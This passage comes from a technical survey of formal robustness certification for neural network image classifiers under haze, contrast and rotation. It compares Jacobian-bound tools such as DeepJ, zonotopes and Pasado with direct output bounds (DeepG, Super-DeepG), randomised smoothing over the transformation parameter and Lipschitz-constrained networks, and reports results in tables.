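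For haze and contrast, the parameter α ranged from 0 to a maximum, and the experiments tested maximums between 0.00006 and 0.63. For rotation, they tested limits between 0.002 and 18 degrees in either direction. Each result is an average over 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. The baseline multiplies separate constants for the perturbation, the normalisation and the network.

The table shows the powers of ten that the bounds span. The lowest bounds come from DeepJ on the narrowest ranges, and the highest come from the baseline. The values are approximate because Laurel and colleagues report them only in log-scale plots.

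| Network | Accuracy | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.3% | 10³–10⁹ | 10⁵–10⁹ | 10⁶–10¹¹ |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 99.0% | 10²–10⁵ | 10⁴–10⁶ | 10⁵–10⁷ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 99.5% | 10²–10¹⁰ | 10⁵–10¹¹ | 10⁶–10¹² |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 56.7% | 10³–10⁹ | 10⁴–10⁹ | 10⁸–10¹¹ |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 67.3% | 10–10⁵ | 10²–10⁶ | 10⁶–10⁷ |
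| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 79.6% | 10⁴–10¹⁰ | 10⁵–10¹⁰ | 10⁹–10¹² |

DeepJ's bound was smaller than the baseline in every case, but the baseline is easy to beat because it includes the global product of the layer norms. For haze, the baseline also doesn't shrink when the range narrows. A pixel of brightness x changes at the rate 1 − x, so the constant of the haze function is at most 1 however narrow the range is. DeepJ's bound does shrink, because a narrower range leaves fewer ReLUs uncertain.

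Depth seems to matter more than any other property of the network. The medium networks have four layers and the other two kinds have seven. The seven-layer networks reach constants thousands of times larger than the four-layer ones.

### What the constants certify

DeepJ's constant L applies to each score separately, so a margin of m is enough to certify parameter changes of up to m/(2L), provided L holds over that whole range.

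With a margin of 10 and a constant of 10⁶, the certified angle is 0.000005 radians, or about 0.0003 degrees. This rotation moves the corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by roughly a ten-thousandth of a pixel. On the large CIFAR-10 network, where the constants start near 10⁹, the certified angle is a thousand times smaller. A bound can therefore be far below the baseline and still be too large to certify a rotation that matters in practice.

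Haze on the medium CIFAR-10 network is the most favourable case. The bound grows as the range widens, so the constant is about 10 only on the narrowest ranges. With a margin of 10, a constant that small would certify 50% haze if it held over the whole range up to 0.5. Certifying 5% haze with the same margin requires a constant of at most 100 over the whole range from 0 to 0.05. The baseline's constant is about 10⁵, which certifies only 0.005% haze. On the large CIFAR-10 network, even DeepJ's smallest constants are around 10⁴, so the same margin certifies at most about 0.05% haze, which changes a black pixel by an eighth of one brightness level.

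A small radius is less limiting with one parameter than with thousands of pixels, because a program can evaluate the network at many closely spaced angles and let each certificate cover the gap to the next. Suppose the constant is 10⁷, about the top of the span for the medium CIFAR-10 network, over the whole range from −10 to 10 degrees. If the margin stays near 10, each evaluation covers 0.000001 radians, so about 350,000 evaluations cover the range, which is feasible for a small network. With a constant of 10¹¹, the number rises to 3.5 billion. Laurel and colleagues did not try this method, and it fails wherever the margin gets close to zero.

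### Why rotation and contrast start so high

On the medium CIFAR-10 network, the rotation constants vary by only about a factor of ten. Even a range of a few thousandths of a degree gives a constant near 10⁶, although a range that narrow should leave very little uncertainty.

The likely cause is the kinks at angle zero. At that angle, every pixel of the new image lies exactly on a pixel of the old one, where four interpolation formulas meet. Any range that includes zero, however narrow, therefore leaves the formula for every pixel undecided. DeepJ has to allow for the slopes of all the neighbouring formulas, and it treats the choice of formula at each pixel as independent of the others.

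Contrast seems to have the same problem on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly black. Raising the contrast pushes a black pixel below zero and clipping returns it to black, so its brightness doesn't change. But at α = 0 the pixel is exactly at the clipping limit, and DeepJ gives its derivative the range [−0.5, 0]. Hundreds of background pixels then add spurious uncertainty. This would explain why the smallest contrast constants are about a thousand times the smallest haze constants on the large MNIST network, while the two differ by a factor of about ten on the CIFAR-10 networks, where the photographs contain few perfectly black or white pixels.

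### Splitting the range

Laurel and colleagues also divided each range into 2, 5, 9 or 25 equal pieces. More pieces gave smaller constants, and with 25 pieces the constants were much smaller than without splitting. But DeepJ's result is the largest constant of any piece, and the piece that includes zero still has its kinks, so splitting can't remove the high starting level for rotation.

Adding up the pieces would waste less of the margin, because a large constant would then reduce it only in proportion to the width of its own piece. Zhang and colleagues integrate over growing balls for the same reason. Suppose the margin is 10 and two neighbouring pieces, each 0.05 wide, have constants of 10 and 90. Using 90 throughout certifies values below 10/180, or about 0.056. If each piece uses its own constant, the margin falls by at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1 in the first and 2 × 90 × 0.05 = 9 in the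 second, which certifies every value below 0.1.

Splitting increases running time roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. The table gives median times in seconds for 100 images on a 14-core processor, first without splitting and then with 25 pieces.

| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | 11 / 259 | 11 / 282 | 25 / 380 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 0.9 / 22 | 0.9 / 22 | 70 / 532 |
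| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 15 / 361 | 15 / 358 | 84 / 881 |

Most of the running time for rotation is spent analyzing the rotation. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the baseline, which runs DeepJ on the perturbation alone, took 66 of the 84 seconds. Splitting into five pieces left fewer uncertain branches, and the slowest run on that network dropped from 735 seconds to 475.

### Two perturbations at once

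For pairs of perturbations, Laurel and colleagues used ten images, one from each class. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the median time for all ten was about 9 seconds for contrast followed by haze and 50 seconds for contrast or haze followed by rotation. Splitting each range into nine pieces produced 81 boxes and raised the time for the pairs with rotation to about 700 seconds.

The constants for haze with rotation and for contrast with rotation were nearly identical. The ℓ∞ norm adds the absolute derivatives for the two parameters, and the derivative for the angle is so much larger that the other barely changes the sum.

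A single constant is a poor summary here, because it imposes the tiny limit for the angle on the haze as well. The Jacobian bound itself contains a separate limit for each parameter. If the scores change by at most 1,000 per unit of haze and 10⁶ per radian, a margin of 10 is safe as long as

2(1,000α + 10⁶|θ|) < 10.

Allocating half the margin to each parameter allows both haze up to 0.0025 and angles up to 0.0000025 radians at once. The combined constant of about 10⁶ limits either parameter to 0.000005.

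### Regions without stationary points

Like RecurJac, DeepJ can rule out stationary points by proving that a derivative keeps its sign. In this case, it is the derivative of the correct class's score with respect to the perturbation parameter. For each image, Laurel and colleagues tried parameter ranges of 20 different widths and split each range into 25 pieces. They added up the widths of the pieces where DeepJ proved that the derivative keeps its sign, and kept the largest total. The totals below are averages over 100 images. Because the certified pieces need not be adjacent, a total is not always the width of a single interval.

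| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.00097 | 0.0020 | 0.000067 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 0.0078 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.00013 | 0.00076 | 0.000019 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.000062 | 0.000075 | 0.00000036 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 0.0042 | 0.0040 | 0.000044 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.0000044 | 0.0000047 | 0.000000023 |

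A haze of 0.0039 changes a black pixel by one brightness level. The certified regions for haze are one or two levels for the medium networks and about a thousandth of a level for the large CIFAR-10 network. The best rotation result, 0.0013 radians, is less than a tenth of a degree.

The smallest entry, an average of 0.000000023, reflects a failure to certify most of the images. The narrowest pieces were about 0.00000045 wide, roughly 20 times that average, so at least 95 of the 100 images must have had no certified piece.

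On MNIST, contrast has larger regions than haze, although its Lipschitz constants are worse. The black pixels probably explain this too. They are a problem only in the piece that starts at α = 0. In all later pieces they are certain to be clipped, so their derivative is zero. The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst piece, which the stationary-point test leaves out.

In a separate experiment, Laurel and colleagues trained seven fully connected MNIST networks with three to nine layers and 30 neurons per hidden layer. The certified regions shrank with depth for every perturbation. The largest were roughly 0.15 for haze, 0.03 for contrast and 0.003 radians for rotation. As with RecurJac's version of this experiment, looser bounds in deeper networks could produce the trend even if the true stationary points were no closer.

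### Zonotopes keep linear relations

Much of the looseness in DeepJ's bounds comes from the dependency problem. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by replacing intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns η₁, η₂, …, each between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same unknown vary together, so their common part can cancel.

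The contrast example from the previous section shows the benefit. For α between 0 and 0.1, write α = 0.05 + 0.05η. The numerator of the derivative for the pixel 0.95 is the sum of two terms,

−0.5(1 − α) = −0.475 + 0.025η  and  0.95 − 0.5α = 0.925 − 0.025η.

The unknown cancels and leaves exactly 0.45, where intervals gave [0.40, 0.50].

Affine operations lose nothing in this representation, but nonlinear ones need an approximation. For a smooth function that curves in one direction, the method takes the slope of the line between the endpoints, centres a line with that slope on the curve, and adds a new unknown for the remaining error. Take the denominator v = 1 − α, which lies between 0.9 and 1. Its reciprocal satisfies

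1/v = 2.1096 − 1.1111v + 0.0015η₂,

up to rounding. An interval for 1/v would be [1, 1.11]. The zonotope confines the error to ±0.0015 and keeps the link to v, so later steps can still use it.

The method represents derivatives in the same way, so it also keeps the relations between a value and its derivative. It can bound second derivatives as well.

Laurel and colleagues tested the method on haze with 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images. The networks were fully connected and used SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU. Three had 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and a larger one had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The method's constants were smaller than those from dual intervals by a factor of up to 6 with three layers, 31 with four, 216 with five, and 11,850 on the larger network.

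These gains are for a haze range of around 0.03, where zonotopes have the largest advantage over intervals. Below 0.001, the two methods gave similar constants because both were precise. On much wider ranges, zonotopes also become loose, so their relative advantage shrinks. On the larger network, zonotopes took an average of 0.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 for intervals.

Zonotopes improve on intervals by enough to matter in practice. On the larger network, the smallest constants were around 1,000, and at a haze range of 0.03 the zonotope bound had barely risen above its level on narrow ranges. The interval constant at 0.03 is thousands of times larger. With a margin of 10 and a constant of 1,000, one evaluation certifies 0.5% haze, and a few chained evaluations would cover 3%. Since both methods are precise on narrow ranges, much of the remaining constant probably reflects real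 sensitivity to haze, which no tighter bound can remove.

### Pasado bounds whole derivative expressions

Differentiation adds many nonlinear operations. One multiplication in a program becomes two in its derivative, and one division becomes four nonlinear operations. Zonotopes approximate these operations one at a time, and each approximation adds error. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pasado, which approximates a whole chain-rule, product-rule or quotient-rule expression in one step.

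Pasado samples the expression at points in the input ranges and fits a plane to the samples by linear regression. The plane alone is not a sound bound, so Pasado finds the largest distance between the plane and the expression, then shifts the plane up and down by that distance to enclose every value. Finding that distance is normally a hard optimisation problem, but Laurel and colleagues prove that for these expressions, checking points on the boundary of the region is enough, apart from a few special cases.

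For example, the derivative of a³ is 3a²a′ by the chain rule. When a and a′ both lie in [0, 1], the zonotope method first approximates a² and then multiplies the result by a′, which leaves an error band 2.25 wide. A regression on evenly spaced points gives a plane close to 1.5a + a′ − 0.75. The value of 3a²a′ stays between 0.75 below this plane and 1.25 above it, so the band is 2 wide. The improvement is small for one expression, but a network repeats the step for every neuron in every layer, and wider bands in one layer produce wider input ranges in the next.

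In the haze experiments on MNIST, Pasado's gain over zonotopes again depended on network depth and haze range. For a five-layer network, Pasado's constants were 4 to 100 times smaller than those from zonotopes for haze ranges above 0.01, and nearly identical for ranges below 0.001. The largest gain was a factor of 182 on the network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and 2,750 on a large convolutional network. On two smaller convolutional networks, it was at most about 50.

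| Network | Intervals | Zonotopes | Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, fully connected | 0.005 s | 0.005 s | 0.135 s |
| 4 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.05 s | 0.36 s | 1.49 s |
| Large convolutional | 115 s | 212 s | 191 s |

Pasado is slower on small networks because of the regressions. On the large convolutional network it was faster than zonotopes, since it introduces fewer unknowns to propagate through later layers.

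Despite the factor of 2,750, the bounds for that network are not useful. Laurel and colleagues tested the convolutional networks only on haze ranges of 0.063 and above, where zonotopes are already very loose. Judging by the scale of their plot, Pasado's constants for the largest network were still above 100,000, so a margin of 10 would certify less than 0.005% haze. Multiplying Pasado's gains over zonotopes by the gains of zonotopes over intervals would also be wrong, because the two papers trained separate networks and the largest gains can occur at different haze ranges.

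Gains outside image classification were smaller. For models from climate science, chemistry and finance, Pasado's derivative bounds were on average 1.3 to 2.8 times tighter than those from zonotopes. Even gains of this size can make a proof possible. For example, in one climate model, only Pasado could prove over 12 time steps that a higher starting temperature always leads to a higher final one.

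Pasado had a similar advantage on a small network that predicts income from census data. Shi and colleagues had varied one feature at a time when testing such a network, but Laurel and colleagues varied five at once, including age and weekly working hours. They counted the derivatives whose sign each method could prove, out of 500 (five for each of 100 people). As the ranges grew from 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations either way, the zonotope count fell almost to zero, while Pasado's stayed high. At 0.4, the range for one person would cover ages from about 33 to 44.

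Neither successor was tested on a network with contrast or rotation in front. RecurJac and the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues could also handle haze, but neither paper includes that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over dual intervals those older methods would already provide.

### Linear bounds for derivatives of larger programs

More recent work on Jacobian bounds comes mainly from control theory, where a network controls a physical system. A common way to prove such a system stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system moves, like the energy of a damped pendulum. The function's rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the system's velocity. If a network represents the function, the proof needs bounds on the product of that network's Jacobian and the velocity, which also varies. This is close to the problem of composed networks.

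*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how αβ-CROWN handles such proofs. Like Shi and colleagues, Li and colleagues add the derivative calculation to the network's graph and bound it with linear relaxations. The graph can also contain multiplication, division, sine, cosine, minimum and maximum. Contrast and rotation are built from these operations, so in principle one graph could hold the perturbation, the normalisation, the network and the derivative of the whole chain. Linear bounds would then replace DeepJ's intervals. Li and colleagues apply the tool to control problems, so its precision on rotated images is unknown.

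Two other papers tighten individual steps. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds a network's Jacobian by linear functions of the input, including the products of successive layers' derivatives. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid, whereas DeepJ replaces each such derivative with a fixed range. For a sigmoid whose input z lies between 2 and 3, that range is 0.045 to 0.105, a width of 0.06. The line between the derivative curve's endpoints and the tangent at 2.5 enclose the curve in a band about 0.005 wide and capture its decrease as z rises.

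Recent work on rotation has mostly avoided using the network's derivatives. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) bounds each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle and passes the result to an ordinary verifier.

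## Can composed networks be certified without bounding derivatives?

Composed networks can be certified without bounding derivatives if the only question is whether the label changes. A certificate for rotation or haze has to show that the correct label's score stays highest over a range of settings, and a program can often prove this without knowing how fast the score changes. There are three main ways to do this.

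| Method | What it proves | Which classifier it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output bounds | The label is the same for every setting in a chosen range | The given network | One verifier run for each piece of the range |
| Smoothing over the parameter | The label is the same within a radius, with high probability | A majority vote over many runs of the network | Hundreds or thousands of network runs per image |
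| Lipschitz by design | The label is the same within a radius | A network trained under a constraint | One network run, plus a constant for the transformation |

Direct output bounds have certified rotations of 10 degrees and more. DeepJ's constants, with a margin of 10, certify rotations of a few thousandths of a degree at best, although the networks were different.

### Pixels as linear functions of the angle

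A verifier such as CROWN needs a description of all the images that can enter the network. A box of pixel ranges is one such description, but it lets every pixel vary separately. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), introduced a tool called DeepG that encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. For a rotation by θ, each pixel gets its own four numbers a, b, c and d such that

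aθ + b ≤ pixel ≤ cθ + d.

This reduces the dependency problem because all the pixels refer to the same θ. Suppose θ lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and a neuron subtracts a pixel equal to 0.5 + 0.9θ from one equal to 0.5 + θ, each with an error of up to 0.005. The intervals for these pixels are [0.405, 0.595] and [0.395, 0.605], so interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−0.2, 0.2]. Subtracting the linear functions instead gives 0.1θ with an error of up to 0.01, so the difference lies in [−0.02, 0.02], a range one tenth as wide.

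DeepG finds the lines in three steps. Balunović and colleagues illustrate them with one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle runs from 0 to π/4 radians:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that stays below these samples and is closest to them on average is 1.07 − 0.90θ.
2. Between the samples, the pixel may dip below this line. DeepG computes that the largest dip is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
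3. It lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90θ, which is a sound lower bound at every angle.

The second step does use a derivative bound, but only for the pixel. DeepG measures the gap between the line and the pixel at the midpoint of an interval of angles. It then bounds the gap's derivative by automatic differentiation with intervals, so the gap can grow from there by at most that bound times half the interval's width. If the resulting bound on the gap is too loose, DeepG splits the interval. A loose derivative bound takes more time but doesn't weaken the final line much, because splitting continues until the error is within the tolerance.

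DeepG fits its linear bounds to the whole transformation at once, much as Pasado does for derivative expressions. Balunović and colleagues compared this with bounding each addition and multiplication in turn. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, while the operation-by-operation linear bounds certified 14% and plain intervals certified none.

### Transformations as extra layers

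Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the transformation as layers in front of the network, so the combined network's only inputs are the parameters. Hue shows how this works. On a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6, the red component of a pure colour is constant on some stretches and a sloping straight line on others. It equals

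1 − σ(h − 1) + σ(h − 2) + σ(h − 4) − σ(h − 5),

where h is the hue and σ is ReLU. One ReLU layer therefore turns a hue into a colour, and a verifier for ReLU networks can analyse the rest as usual.

On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, these layers certified an average hue change of 21 degrees around the wheel, or 58 degrees after splitting the range. A box of separate pixel ranges certified only 1.7 degrees. A grid search found the first label change at 87 degrees on average. (Each certificate covers one randomly chosen rival class.)

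Rotation is much harder to certify because an original pixel's weight in a rotated one is zero at most angles and rises sharply at a few, so linear bounds on it are loose. Without splitting the range of angles, Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average of 0.006 degrees on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network. They estimate that ordinary splitting would need around 40,000 pieces. To reduce computation, they compute pre-activation ranges for each piece, merge the ranges, and construct one set of linear bounds for all the pieces together.

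Some splitting is unavoidable with these methods. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass with shared linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. A minus sign rotated by 90 degrees is a vertical bar, and the average of the two is a grey plus sign. A single pass over all rotations from 0 to 90 degrees could therefore succeed only if the network gave the plus sign the same label as the minus sign.

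Layers of this kind don't have to be differentiable or even continuous, because Mohapatra and colleagues require only linear bounds on each activation. Rounding to 256 levels has no Lipschitz constant, but the rounded value is always within half a step of the original, so two parallel lines enclose it. If a transformation has only finitely many settings, such as shifts by whole pixels, no bounds are necessary because every setting can be tested. Mohapatra and colleagues tested every shift, which took at most 1.4 seconds on average for the networks they tried.

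*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends linear bound propagation from layers to any graph of operations with known linear bounds. Its backward algorithm starts with a coefficient of 1 at the output and passes coefficients back to earlier results. If a result feeds several operations, the algorithm adds the coefficients from all of them before going further back. For x − x, the coefficients 1 and −1 add to 0, so the bound is exactly 0, where interval arithmetic gave [−1, 1]. In a composed network, the angle feeds every pixel, so its coefficient sums the contributions from all of them.

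Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are sound. Their software handles transformers, and the set of allowed inputs need not be a ball. For a sentiment classifier, for example, the set can contain every version of a text in which up to a given number of words are replaced with synonyms.

### Certified angles and running times

With splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues certified MNIST networks against average rotations of 43 to 46 degrees. The smallest rotations that a grid search found to change the label were 46 to 51 degrees. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the certified rotations were 15 and 11 degrees, while the smallest label-changing rotations found by the grid search were 38 and 31 degrees. The gap on CIFAR-10 could come from loose bounds or from label changes that the search missed between grid points.

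Balunović and colleagues fixed the range and counted how many correctly classified images they could certify. They trained the first two networks below on randomly transformed images and adversarial examples, and the residual network on adversarial examples. The attack tries 100 random settings per image.

| Network | Transformation | Attack succeeds | Intervals certify | DeepG certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
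| MNIST, 9,618 neurons | Rotation up to ±30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,216 neurons | Rotation up to ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 312,000 neurons | Rotation up to ±2° | – | 1.3% | 91.1% |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, DeepG and the attack together leave 1.4% of the images undecided. Combined transformations leave more images undecided. For rotation up to 2 degrees with shearing up to 2%, the attack succeeded on 5.6% of images and DeepG certified 54.2%, which leaves about 40% undecided. On the residual network, the verifier took an average of 528 seconds per image.

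Training accounts for part of this success. For translations of up to two pixels, DeepG certified only 12% of images on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, and the attack succeeded on 52%. Training with random translations and adversarial examples raised the certified share to 77%.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made DeepG much faster in *Certified geometric robustness*. DeepG uses an optimisation program to find the line for each pixel. Their version, Super-DeepG, relies instead on the fact that the best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. It tries each sample, computes the best slope through it from a formula, and keeps the best line. It also replaces repeated splitting with a fixed grid of angles. A graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once, and the result becomes a first layer of the network in Xu and colleagues'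 software.

The table gives the share of all test images, including misclassified ones, that were certified, and the time per image. On CIFAR-10 the network's ordinary accuracy was 74%, so certifying 65% leaves little room for improvement.

| Test, in pieces of 1° | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 98% in 211 s | 98% in 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 65% in 2,390 s | 65% in 7.6 s |

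The speedups of 526 and 315 times come from both a better algorithm and faster hardware, since DeepG ran on a CPU. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees on a TinyImageNet network not trained on rotated images.

Another approach is to split the range of transformations into very small pieces and use plain intervals on each. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers who developed DeepJ, introduced FGV, an interval verifier that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones and therefore fast enough to use during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, in about a second each. FGV used much smaller pieces, 0.0002 degrees compared with 0.0125 degrees for Super-DeepG.

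Intervals did much worse on the CIFAR-10 network without that training. FGV reached 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees and did not improve with pieces ten times smaller, which took 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.9 seconds with pieces of one degree and ten samples. Keeping track of how each pixel depends on the angle helped more here than dividing the range into smaller pieces.

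More elaborate enclosures can also be less efficient than splitting. Batten and colleagues bound each pixel with several line segments instead of one line. On MNIST with 6-degree pieces, their method certified 91% of images in 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG certified 86% in 1.1 seconds each. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.4 seconds each. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues could not run Batten's method, so they used its published results for the comparison.

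### Two sources of variation at once

Recent work on physics simulation shows how much tighter bounds become when a program tracks all the quantities that vary together. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) studies neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input and return another function. One example is the Poisson equation on a square. The input a could be a distribution of electric charge, and the output u is the resulting potential at every point.

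Hsiang and colleagues let the input change by up to 0.001 at every point, then bound how far the output can vary anywhere in the square. The program divides the square into 2,048 × 2,048 cells. Both the position and the perturbation of the input vary inside each cell, and plain intervals do not capture how hidden values depend on either.

The first improvement replaces the constant bounds in each cell with surfaces that interpolate between values at the cell's four corners, which preserves the slope of a function across the cell. The second splits the network's response to the perturbation into a linear part and a remainder. Effects of opposite sign can then cancel in the linear part, and only the small remainder becomes an interval. This is the same idea as writing pixels as linear functions of an angle, except that the perturbation is now a function. Hsiang and colleagues tested each improvement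 separately on the same network.

| Bounds across a cell | Response to the perturbation | Certified width of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Intervals | 0.1275 |
| Interpolated | Intervals | 0.0401 |
| Constant | Linear part and remainder | 0.0873 |
| Interpolated | Linear part and remainder | 0.00046 |

Using both methods makes the bound about 274 times tighter. The two middle widths add up to almost exactly the first one, which suggests that each method removes a separate part of the looseness. On the Burgers equation, which describes a viscous fluid, either method alone reduced the width from 5.0 to about 4, while both together reduced it to 0.025.

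The final Poisson width is still 7.5 times the largest variation that a search found. The network has only two Fourier layers, which combine values from the whole square. Hsiang and colleagues report that the looseness from input perturbations grows exponentially with depth, which is why they did not certify the robustness of an eight-layer weather model. Their experiment is evidence about the dependency problem, not about rotated images.

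### Voting over the parameter

Randomised smoothing usually adds noise to the pixels, so it certifies a ball in pixel space, which fits haze and rotation poorly. Adding the noise to the transformation's parameter avoids this problem. For haze, the classifier adds random amounts of haze to the image it receives, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

The classifier adds random haze on top of the real haze, so the guarantee requires that two transformations in a row act like one whose parameter is the sum of theirs. Haze of degree α multiplies each pixel's distance from white by 1 − α, so two layers of haze multiply it by the product of their factors. The parameter s = −ln(1 − α) is therefore additive, as required. Negative values of s remove haze.

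Suppose the random s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the network returns the winning label with probability q. The theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then guarantees that the vote returns the same label for all haze with

s < τ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. This has the same form as dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The quantity Φ⁻¹(q) acts as the margin, and it cannot change faster than 1/τ as s changes, whatever network is doing the voting. The noise supplies the constant, so nobody has to analyse the network's derivatives.

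The probability q is unknown, so the program estimates it from samples. It uses a small first batch of votes to select the label and n further votes to estimate q. If all n match the label, q is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With τ = 0.2, 100 unanimous votes certify 26% haze, 1,000 certify 39% and 100,000 certify 53%. If the network returns the label for only 90% of the random haze levels, no number of votes can certify more than 23%.

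Brau and colleagues list general drawbacks of randomised smoothing: the smoothed classifier takes a lot of computation to run, and greater confidence requires even more. However, the method treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's depth or architecture.

Rotation breaks the condition on sums because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Shifting a row of pixels has the same problem. If we shift the values 0, 1, 0 half a pixel to the right and then half a pixel back, we get 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, although the two shifts sum to zero. A smoothing certificate for rotation therefore also has to account for interpolation error. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who want to detect runways as aircraft land, rule out smoothing because they need guarantees without a probability of failure.

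### Networks with a known constant

Designers can limit a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of measuring it after training. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. One run of the network gives the margin m, and m/√2 is a certified ℓ2 radius.

For a composed network f∘n∘p, the certificate becomes

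|change in the parameter| < m / (√2 · L_f · L_n · L_p).

Here L_f is at most 1 by design and L_n is the reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation, so only L_p remains to be found. This is easy for haze on a fixed image. Haze moves the pixels along a straight line towards white, so L_p is the ℓ2 distance from the image to pure white. A mid-grey 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, each 0.5 from white, so the distance is about 28. If the radius of 0.24 that Brau and colleagues computed for one CIFAR-10 image applied to this image in raw pixel units, it would certify just under 1% haze.

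For rotation, finding L_p requires bounding the derivative of the interpolation formula, which a tool such as DeepJ could do. The bound should be tighter than one for a deep network because the formula is much shorter. As a rough illustration, if every pixel value changes at a rate of at most 1 per radian, L_p is √3072, or about 55, and the radius of 0.24 certifies rotations of up to 0.25 degrees in either direction. If each evaluation had the same radius, about 40 evenly spaced evaluations would cover all angles from −10 to 10 degrees, compared with 350,000 in the earlier example with a DeepJ constant of 10⁷.

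The product can still be loose, because L_f allows for the worst direction in pixel space even if the transformation never moves the image that way. The method also can't certify an existing network without retraining it. Brau and colleagues add that training must move the decision boundary away from the data, because knowing a smaller constant is not enough to make certificates large.

### When the derivative is the property wanted

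Direct output bounds do not limit how fast a score changes within its range. Suppose a score stays between 3 and 8 for all rotations up to 10 degrees. That bound still allows the score to change by 5 between two angles only 0.01 degrees apart. A Lipschitz constant of 100 per radian limits the change to less than 0.02. Anyone who wants to know how sensitive a model is, for example to check that it treats similar people similarly, needs a Lipschitz bound.

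Proving monotonicity also requires derivatives. A loose bound on the difference between the scores at two ages can't prove that the score rises with age, because the ages may be arbitrarily close. The difference can then be arbitrarily close to zero, so any looseness makes its lower bound negative. Dividing by the difference in age removes this problem, and the quotient approaches the derivative as the ages approach each other. This is why Shi and colleagues could use their Jacobian bounds to prove monotonicity. Ruling out stationary points requires derivative bounds for a more basic reason, which is that a stationary point is defined as a point where the derivatives are zero.

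Physics provides a further case. For the Poisson equation in one dimension, −u″ = a, checking whether a network's prediction u obeys the equation means bounding its second derivative with respect to position. Hsiang and colleagues proved for one network that −u″ and a differ by at most 0.1105 anywhere on an interval of length 1, and that the prediction is wrong by at most 0.0024 at the ends. A standard result for this equation then limits the error everywhere to

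0.1105/8 + 0.0024 ≈ 0.016.

The actual error was about 0.003. The proof does not use the exact solution, so the same check would work on problems where nobody knows it.
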